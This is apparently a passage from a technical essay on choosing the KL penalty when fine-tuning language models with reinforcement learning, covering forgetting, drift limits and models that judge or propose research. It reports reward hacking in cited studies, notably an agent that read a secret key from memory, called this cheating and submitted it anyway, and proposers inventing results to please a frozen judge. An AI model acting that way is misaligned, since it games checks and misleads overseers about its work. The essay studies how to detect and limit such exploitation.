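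These limits can be enough without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million responses, while the KL from the initial model rose and then fluctuated without diverging.

### How much an unpenalised policy forgets

Training on the policy's own responses also favours solutions near the starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this in *RL's Razor* by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. They then measured how much each language model had forgotten, using unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense,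 instruction following and programming.

Dozens of models were trained with different settings to find the best trade-off each method could reach between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a lot, most of all on mathematics.

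Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting in a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. They defined forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in a quadratic fit.

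| Change between the original and trained model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight changes, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Forward KL here is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the original model's answers and grows large when the trained model assigns low probability to answers the original would give. The penalty weighted by β uses the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Shenfeld and colleagues measured both on inputs from the new task, so a team can track them without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

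The relationship with forward KL was weaker in language models (R² of 0.71) than in the toy task (0.96), and Lambert's lecture quotes only the toy-task figure. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The two directions of KL did almost equally well on the toy task, so these results don't suggest that the usual penalty targets the wrong quantity.

Two further experiments help explain why reinforcement learning forgot less. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of training on the policy's own responses from that of penalising wrong ones. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while one that trained on correct and incorrect responses written by others behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the responses therefore affected forgetting more than the use of wrong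 answers did.

In the second, they calculated the even-or-odd labels that would give full accuracy with the least KL from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning without a penalty tends to stay close to the starting model but does not necessarily find the closest solution.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of this tendency. They model policy-gradient training as repeatedly keeping the correct responses and fitting the policy to them. For right-or-wrong rewards and a suitably simple family of policies, this converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. In the ideal case where the policy can be any distribution, training without a penalty therefore ends at the original model restricted to correct answers, which the KL-penalised optimum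 also approaches as β falls to zero.

Ordinary gradient steps can take the policy farther from the reference than necessary. Suppose the reference gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer 70%. The closest policy with a 99% success rate gives A 66% of the time and B 33%, at 1.14 nats from the reference. Simple policy-gradient training raises A's logit faster than B's because A is more common. With very small steps along the exact gradient, the policy reaches 99% success with A at 92% and B at 7%, at 1.35 nats from the reference.

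B's share of the correct answers has fallen from a third to a fifteenth, with only 0.2 nats of extra KL. A low KL is therefore weak evidence that a run has preserved variety, which matters when users sample several attempts. If A were a fake solution that passed the check, the same process would favour it over a rarer genuine one, even though both earn the same reward. A substantial KL penalty would resist this shift.

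Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs show that a team can often train without a KL penalty and lose little on other tasks. None of the runs had a penalty, so they do not show whether adding one would reduce forgetting further. The results in *TMAX* also suggest that training without a penalty need not hurt other tasks. Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on command-line tasks raised its score on a benchmark of software bugs from 44.0% to 53.5%, and on competition mathematics from 73.3% to 91.1%. However, those skills are related to the training tasks, and the evaluation did not cover conversation or safety.

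### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Recipes that drop the reference model often tighten a different limit: how far the policy being trained may differ from the policy that generated the latest responses. The two can differ even before training on those responses begins. Agent training usually uses one program to generate responses and another to compute updates, and small numerical differences between the programs result in slightly different probabilities for the same token. To keep the hardware busy, the generating program may also run a copy of the policy that is several updates old. Ivison and colleagues allow this copy to lag by up to four steps.

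In their pilot experiments, training was stable when tasks took fewer than five rounds of tool use and became less stable beyond ten. Many of their tasks need more than 20 rounds. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, concludes that drift from the sampling policy has overtaken drift from the initial model as the main cause of failure in such training.

One remedy is to reduce the numerical mismatch. Ivison and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher precision, which removed most of the large discrepancies for Qwen 3.5. They also replaced GRPO's clipping with divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which leaves a token out of the update if its probabilities under the training and sampling policies differ by more than a threshold, which they set to 0.1.

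Clipping instead limits the ratio of the two probabilities, usually to within 20% of 1. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, well outside the limit, though the policy has hardly changed. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the limit, but the difference of 0.15 exceeds the DPPO threshold. In *TMAX*, collapses were milder with DPPO than with GRPO, and sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also made them milder. Lambert describes similar rules in the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes, which drop tokens whose probabilities have shifted too much.

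A penalty can also restrain each update. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the GRPO baseline's penalty towards the sampling policy made training collapse when rewards were sparse. This result supports restraining each update, which a recipe can do without a reference model. It does not support anchoring to the initial model.

These limits do not replace an anchor, because they reset with each new batch. With a threshold of 0.1, a token's probability can rise by 0.09 per batch, from 0.01 to 0.91 in ten batches, without triggering the limit. If each step exploits a flaw in the reward, limiting drift from the sampling policy makes the exploitation more gradual but does not prevent it.

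### When dropping the penalty is safe

The evidence favours β = 0 when the reward has a ceiling, the check is right far more often than wrong on nearly every prompt, and the team can measure success on held-out tasks often enough to stop in time. The run also needs some other limit on each update. The team should separately test any important abilities that the reward does not cover, because nothing in the objective preserves them.

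A learned reward usually fails the first two conditions. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, the penalty made little difference when an answer key supplied the reward, but accuracy collapsed without it when a small language model did the grading. The answer key, rather than the subject matter, therefore makes β = 0 safe.

Answer keys can contain errors too. Random errors don't necessarily change where a run without a KL penalty ends up, as long as J stays positive, but the policy can learn systematic errors.

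Automated checks for agents are often less exact than answer keys. For a later version of *TMAX*, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their 14,601 training tasks. It classified 76% as having checks too weak to confirm that the agent had fully completed the task, another 11% as leaking the answer or the tests, and 8% as having no problem. The first version of their model had trained on these tasks without a KL penalty, and its score on Terminal-Bench Lite still rose from 41.9% to 57.2%. Weak checks can evidently still be informative, as the J condition would suggest.

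The team repaired most of the flawed tasks and discarded the rest. The later 9-billion-parameter model scores 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 27% for the first version, though the software around the model also changed. The team briefly inspected the later model's work and found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it read the key from the program's memory. It called this cheating in its reasoning, then submitted the answer anyway. Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark, but a weaker check in training could have rewarded them.

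A team can look for reward hacking during training by applying a slower, stricter check to a sample of the responses that passed the training check. If the share that also passes the stricter check starts to fall while the training reward rises, the policy is learning to satisfy the training check in ways the team didn't intend. Repairing the training check addresses the cause. If that isn't possible, the team should treat the reward as a proxy and set the KL budget accordingly.

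## Setting the coefficient for models that judge research

A research judge predicts which of two papers or ideas will do better, and is rewarded for matching a recorded outcome, such as which paper has more citations. Labels taken from these outcomes contain mistakes, but the judge cannot change them. A research proposer writes new ideas, which have no recorded outcome, so a frozen judge usually scores them during training. The proposer can raise its score by finding ideas that the judge overrates, so it needs the KL anchor more than the judge does.

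In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with a KL coefficient of 0.03 and a proposer with a coefficient of 0.001. Both runs used GRPO with rewards divided by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying each coefficient by that standard deviation gives the equivalent coefficient for the undivided reward. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.46, so 0.03 is equivalent to 0.014. The proposer's reward is the share of comparisons an idea wins against the seven others sampled for the same prompt. If the frozen judge ranks all eight consistently, the standard deviation is 0.33, so 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0003. On these figures, the proposer's anchor was about 40 times weaker than the judge's, relative to its reward.

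### Training a judge on past outcomes

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs from papers posted to arXiv through 2024. They matched papers by subfield and date, and kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30%. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. In testing, an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders of the pair, so random guessing would score 25%.

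On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, training raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% for Qwen3-30B and from 64.7% to 80.9% for Qwen3-4B. Both models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so one pass over the data at β = 0.03 caused little forgetting.

The test measures early popularity more than lasting value, because the papers were only 7 to 19 months old when Tong and colleagues counted their citations in July 2026. It is also not a strict forecast. The judge's prompt gives 10 December 2025 as today's date, which suggests that the citations used for training were counted around then. If so, the counts include citations from 2025 papers, which show what topics were popular in the test year.

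Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two methods scored higher on a given benchmark, a more objective outcome. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and set the reward at 3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, plus a small reward for the right format. They set β to 0.00001, hoping that even a tiny penalty would keep the grammar consistent.

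Partway through training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. Mule and colleagues raised β to 0.0001 and penalised responses under 600 characters, after which the model repeated three or four sentences before each answer. It worked better to fine-tune the model on explanations taken from papers, which they had for 170 pairs, before reinforcement learning. This model reasoned coherently and scored 71.4%, close to the 72.7% scored without the fine-tuning.

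This result doesn't rule out using a KL penalty to preserve reasoning, because a coefficient of 0.0001 barely constrains the policy and the length penalty was introduced at the same time. The original model reasoned before answering, so a much larger β might have kept the trained model doing so.

Ordinary supervised training on the winners' labels, which uses no KL coefficient, scored 77.1%, so a team that needs predictions without explanations could reasonably start there. However, those test pairs come from the same years as the training pairs. On 705 pairs from other fields, drawn from papers published in 2024 or later, the supervised model scored 45.7% and the best model trained by reinforcement learning scored 49.1%. Both models scored more than 20 points lower when the field and the period changed together.

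In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The outcomes of these questions, like those of research, were noisy and delayed. They started the KL coefficient at 0.005 and reset the reference model at the start of each outer iteration.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast outcomes, showing it each of 10,000 questions once, in date order. They tested it on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The reward was minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The best algorithm lowered the average squared error from 0.215 to 0.199, while market prices scored 0.151. Showing the model old questions again caused severe overfitting because it learned the answers.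 A single pass therefore provided some of the protection against overfitting that one might otherwise seek from a larger β.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation was also a problem, because it pushed the model towards certainty. Suppose an event has a 93% chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the bolder forecast earns 0.01 more. If it doesn't, the bolder forecast earns 0.19 less. The forecast of 0.9 therefore earns 0.004 more on average. Division makes both differences the same size, so training favours the bolder forecast, which scores higher 93% of the time. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. A research judge that reports probabilities would face the same problem, and no choice of β would fix it.

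### Training a proposer against a frozen judge

Tong and colleagues trained their proposer on 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025. For each paper, the proposer wrote eight follow-up ideas as titles and abstracts, and the 4-billion-parameter judge compared every pair. The trained 30-billion-parameter proposer beat its starting model in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the prompts came from papers published later. A proposer trained with rewards from an untrained judge won 73.0% and 70.5%, respectively.

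Three other language models decided those comparisons by majority vote, using the same prompt as the judge in training. Their votes match citation outcomes on 84.4% of the judge's test pairs, but those pairs are real papers. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the result shows that other models, like the judge used in training, rate the ideas favorably.

The proposals also contain claims that no reader could check. In one example, the trained proposer describes a method nobody has built and claims that it recovers more correct answers across mathematics, programming and science. The untrained model also invented results, so training did not introduce the problem. But a judge trained on the abstracts of finished papers is unlikely to penalize such claims, and a weakly anchored proposer could learn to exaggerate them further.

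The tournament makes overoptimisation hard to notice. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate within a group is always 50%, whether the ideas are getting better or worse. The training signal doesn't fade either, since some ideas always beat others. To measure progress, a team would have to compare each checkpoint's ideas with a fixed set from the reference model.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose research ideas suited to individual researchers, using a KL coefficient of zero and no entropy bonus. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas. For each of these five raters, the team trained a reward model on the ratings, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-8B. They relied on changes to the reward to prevent exploitation. A second model rewrote every idea in neutral language before scoring, and a third judged quality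 and subtracted points for weaknesses such as invented results, repackaged work and impractical plans.

The quality judge was the part of the method that mattered most. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language models whose taste had been modelled, compared ideas from the full method with ideas from versions that each lacked one part.

| Part removed | Full version preferred, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
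| Reward model for the researcher's taste | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

A policy trained on taste alone did far worse than one trained on quality alone, which is consistent with it exploiting the taste model. No version had a KL penalty, so we can't tell how much of the damage one would have prevented. The human evidence is weaker. The two PhD researchers preferred their own proposer's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a margin that large about one time in six.

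| Model | β | Source of the reward | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, judge | 0.03 | Citation counts | Citations of later papers |
| Tong and colleagues, proposer | 0.001 | Frozen judge | Votes of three language models |
| Mule and colleagues, judge | 0.00001, then 0.0001 in one variant | Benchmark results | Other benchmark results, some from later papers |
| Gu and colleagues, proposer | 0 | Frozen reward model and quality judge | Choices of the modelled researcher |
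| Turtel and colleagues, event forecaster | 0.005 at the start, with reference resets | Event outcomes | Outcomes of later events |

None of the four studies seems to have swept β and compared the resulting models on real outcomes. Mule and colleagues tried two values but changed the reward at the same time. The coefficients in the table allowed a run to finish, but nobody knows whether they are near the best ones.

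### How much early outcomes reveal

Citations accumulate for decades, so a team that wants recent training data has to use early counts. Two studies measured how much of the variation in later counts the early ones explain. *High-Ranked Social Science Journal Articles Can Be Identified from Early Citation Information* (Stern, 2014) compared articles' early citation ranks with their ranks six years after publication. *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici, 2019) predicted citations after nine years and also used the journal's impact factor, which helped mainly in the first two years.

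| Years after publication | Economics, six-year ranks | Chemical engineering, nine-year citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 16% |
| 1 | 53% | 45% |
| 2 | 77% | 67% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well early counts predict later totals, because the later total includes the earlier citations. In economics, citations from the first three years made up 40% of the six-year total by the end of 2009. At three years, Abramo and colleagues' model explained an average of 83% of the variation in clinical medicine and 69% in mathematics, and it was less accurate for papers with few citations.

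Early citation counts seem to predict later totals less well over a longer horizon. Stern quotes rank correlations that Wang calculated in 2013 between the early citations of articles published in 1980 and their total citations after 31 years. If the ranks are related in the way two normal variables would be, we can convert each correlation into the chance that, of two papers, the one with more early citations also has more after 31 years.

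| Years counted | Rank correlation with 31-year total | Early leader still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.266 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.754 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.871 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.948 | 90% |

*Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) found even lower correlations for highly cited papers, the ones a research judge most needs to find. *Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) measured how long the top group takes to settle. It took three to four years in physics, and five or more in mathematics, before at least 80% of the group stayed the same when the citation window was extended again.

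*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes several studies that nonetheless support short citation windows, because indicators built from many papers hardly change when the window grows. That finding applies to averages, but a research judge learns from individual pairs, where the errors are much larger.

Some of the error is also systematic. *Professional and citizen bibliometrics* explains that a citation window of two or three years favours work at the research front over contributions whose influence builds slowly. A judge can learn this error because it can recognise a fashionable topic from an abstract. *TastyBench* tests models on predicting how quickly papers gather citations, and says that this measure may be a flawed proxy for good research choices.

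Expert opinion arrives sooner than citations but can be noisier. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals, with four researchers per proposal. When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed 53% of the time. Researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On judgments they now held with strong confidence, they agreed with researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

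The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with its labels 77% of the time. The estimate often combines scores from two people who each saw only one proposal in the pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best model tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

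Agreement can be turned into a rough reliability. If scores are normally distributed and researchers' errors are independent, two researchers agree on a pair with probability

1/2 + arcsin(λ)/π,

where λ is the reliability of one researcher's scores. Agreement of 53% gives λ = 0.09, and 68% gives 0.54. The lower figure rests on 370 comparisons, so anything from 0 to about 0.25 is plausible. If experts share the same misconceptions, their agreement overstates how often they are right. Some of the disagreement may also come from haste, since a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

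Gu and colleagues' data suggest that a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for a particular researcher's. A reward model trained on the ratings of one of two PhD researchers ordered the other's pairs correctly about 75% of the time. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered 54% and 46% of the two researchers' pairs correctly, though it also received different inputs.

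### Choosing the KL budget by backtest

No published study seems to have tested a way of choosing β for models that judge or propose research. The procedure proposed here combines the results above and is also untested. It starts with a backtest, which replays the decision as it would have looked at an earlier date.

A team could, for example, train a judge on papers published by the end of 2021, using only the citations they had received by then. The team would try several coefficients, say 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, save checkpoints during each run, and measure each checkpoint's KL from the reference. It would then score every checkpoint on papers published in 2022, using their citations up to the present. The team should use the KL at which accuracy on these later papers peaks as the budget for the live run, rather than reuse the coefficient that produced it.

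Both the papers and the labels must be frozen at the cutoff date. The starting model is a harder problem, because a model pretrained on text from 2025 may already have learned which papers from 2022 became famous. The β that scores best in the backtest could then be the one that best preserves or brings out that memory, which would be useless for judging new papers.

Tong and colleagues checked for this by testing on papers published after each model's release, but that shortens the horizon. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so by December 2026 its clean test papers are at most about two years old. A team could run one backtest with an older model and a long horizon and another with a current model and a short horizon, then see whether they peak at similar distances. Turtel and colleagues also excluded questions whose outcome might have leaked through misdated news articles, which matters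 for any judge with access to search.

The backtest will give a range of good budgets. Tong and colleagues' larger judge gained 11.4 points on later papers. If the gold-model law for reinforcement learning held here, overshooting the best KL by a factor of two would lose 8% of that gain, or 0.9 points. If two checkpoints differed in correctness on a tenth of the pairs, detecting a 0.9-point difference would take about 4,800 pairs, five times as many as in Tong and colleagues' test. This imprecision does little harm, because the budgets that the test can't distinguish are nearly equally good.

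A more serious objection is that past cohorts may not resemble future ones. A judge trained on papers from before a new method took over its field would have learned patterns that soon stopped working, and the best distance from the reference may change then too. The team can measure some of this risk by repeating the backtest with several cutoff dates. If the peak stays at a similar KL, the budget is probably safe to reuse. If it moves around, the lowest KL among the peaks is the prudent choice, since undershooting does less harm than overshooting under the same law. The team should also keep one cohort out of the search, or it may pick a budget that only happens to suit its test papers.

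A proposer is harder to backtest, because an idea it writes today for a 2021 prompt has no citations. The team can instead adapt the gold-model experiments. It trains one judge on outcomes known in 2021 and another on outcomes known now, trains proposers against the older judge with different KL coefficients, and scores their ideas with the newer judge. The KL at which the newer judge's score peaks shows roughly how far a proposer can move from its reference model before it exploits errors that later evidence would have corrected. Both judges learn from citations, so this test misses errors they share, and the team should treat the resulting KL budget as an upper limit.

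### Weighting outcomes by age

The β₀/λ rule offers a way to use both old outcomes, which are reliable but describe past research, and recent ones, which are timely but noisy. If backtests on fully matured outcomes support a coefficient of β₀ = 0.05, the rule gives 0.25 for outcomes with a reliability of λ = 0.2 and 0.10 for outcomes with λ = 0.5.

For right-or-wrong labels, the relevant reliability is twice the probability that the label is right, minus one. The 31-year figures give 0.18 for citations counted after one year and 0.56 for citations counted after three, so 0.2 and 0.5 are reasonable round numbers. A team interested in scientific value should use lower numbers, because even the final citation count is only a proxy for that value.

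In practice, it is simpler to keep β at 0.05 and multiply the rewards by 0.2 or 0.5, which also makes young outcomes contribute less to each update. In standard GRPO, this multiplier has to be applied after dividing by the standard deviation.

The rule assumes that the policy can learn the errors. If a paper falls behind in its first year by pure luck, the judge can't predict that from the abstract. Such errors average out, so the team should multiply β₀ by the reliability, which gives 0.01 and 0.025 instead of 0.25 and 0.10. For one-year-old labels, the coefficients under the two assumptions differ by a factor of 25.

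The team can use old papers to test which assumption is closer to the truth. They train a judge only on the papers' first-year citations, then score its answers on held-out pairs against both first-year and ten-year labels. If early errors are mostly luck, the judge should do better on the ten-year labels than on the first-year labels. For example, if luck makes 22% of first-year labels wrong, a judge that picks the long-term winner 75% of the time would match only 64% of the first-year labels. If the judge does worse on the ten-year labels, it has learned what makes papers popular quickly, and a larger coefficient is justified.

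Once the judge is frozen, its errors are fixed for the proposer, so dividing by the judge's reliability is the safer choice. That reliability should come from comparing the judge's scores with matured outcomes, because its accuracy on recent papers mostly shows how well it predicts early citations.

### Widening the budget in stages

While new outcomes are pending, the policy should stay within the KL budget that the backtest supports. A controller with a lower bound on β can keep it within that budget, as long as the team still measures the policy's distance from the original model after resetting the reference.

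The team should raise the KL budget only when matured outcomes show that the policy judges research better at its current KL than it did closer to the reference model. One way to check is to compare the policy with a checkpoint saved at half its KL. If the policy is clearly better, the team can raise the budget, at most doubling it. If the two are indistinguishable, the team keeps the budget where it is, and if the policy is worse, the team returns to the checkpoint.

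This rule tends to stop in a sensible place because the improvement becomes too small to detect as the policy approaches the peak. Under the gold-model law, raising the KL from a quarter of its best value to half adds 10% of the peak gain, and raising it from half to the best value adds only 5%.

More data of the same kind is a weak reason to raise the KL budget. If the budget grows with log M, where M is the number of pairs, doubling Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs would justify raising it by only 5%.

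Waiting three years for citations at each of four stages would take longer than any model stays in use, but much of the waiting can happen in parallel. A team can train extra checkpoints at two and four times the KL budget, have them make predictions about today's papers, and store those predictions without acting on them. When the outcomes arrive, the team can evaluate all the KL distances at once. The results apply to the old model, but they indicate how far a similar successor can move from its reference model when trained on similar data.

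Storing the predictions also keeps them from influencing the outcomes. If a funder acted on a judge's forecasts, the favoured projects would get more money and attention, and probably more citations. The judge would then look more accurate than it was, and the staged rule would widen its budget as a result.

### Blind spots and research nobody carried out

A strong anchor preserves the reference model's blind spots, including those it picked up from experts' writing. Suppose the reference proposes an unusual idea one time in a million, and the idea deserves a reward of 1 while everything else deserves 0. The optimal policy proposes it about one time in 18,000 at β = 0.25, 2% of the time at β = 0.10, and over 99% of the time at β = 0.05. A coefficient chosen to guard against noisy first-year citations would therefore suppress nearly all ideas of this kind.

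Lowering β helps only if the reward model gives good unconventional ideas high scores. A judge trained on citations has learned to predict what the research community already values, so a proposer that moves further from its reference to raise its score may become more conventional. A better remedy is to generate a small share of proposals with a policy less tightly anchored to the reference, keep those proposals out of the main training loop, and have people test some of them.

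Testing matters because outcomes exist only for research that somebody carried out. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures whether models anticipate papers later published in a field, treats those papers as a record of what the field chose to pursue, not as a standard of merit. An idea that matches no later paper may still be a valuable direction that nobody pursued. But in a blinded study, experts judged unmatched AI ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so overlooked good ideas don't explain the whole gap between AI and human work.

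The missing outcomes also distort the judge, because its training pairs contain finished papers and hardly any projects that failed and went unpublished. A proposer can easily write ideas that resemble those failed projects, and the judge's scores for them are mostly guesswork. A backtest on published papers can't reveal this problem at any β.

The most direct evidence would come from carrying out a random sample of ideas, including some that the judge ranks low, but this is expensive. With 50 ideas from the trained proposer and 50 from the reference, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so only a large improvement would be detectable. A sample of that size could still reveal that most of the proposer's ideas fail, which a language model judge might miss. *rTaste* (2026) cites evidence that language models lean strongly towards approval when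 asked whether a proposal is sound. Pairwise comparison avoids part of that bias, because the judge has to choose one idea even if it would approve both, but it can't show whether either idea would work.

### Improving the outcome measure

Improving the measure may increase true reward more than tuning β. In the model with normally distributed rewards and errors, the gain in true reward at a fixed KL is proportional to the square root of the reliability. Using three-year instead of one-year citations raises the squared correlation with the 31-year total from 0.07 to 0.57, which would multiply the gain by 2.8. By comparison, ending a run at half or double the best KL loses less than a tenth of the gain.

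Improving expert ratings offers similar returns. Averaging four independent ratings would raise reliability from 0.09 to about 0.29 and increase the gain by a factor of 1.8. Discussion and filtering for confidence raised Baig and colleagues' estimated reliability from 0.09 to 0.54, although the filter did so partly by discarding the hardest comparisons. The discussions also uncovered simple misreadings of the proposals, which no setting of β could have corrected.

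In some fields, quick experiments can replace opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments on machine-learning tasks, and compares its results with those of human experts who had the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt sets the standard. These results arrive within days instead of years, so a team could use them directly to compare values of β in a sweep. However, they cover only the choice of experiments for a given problem, not the choice of problem, which is the part of research judgment whose outcomes take longest to arrive.
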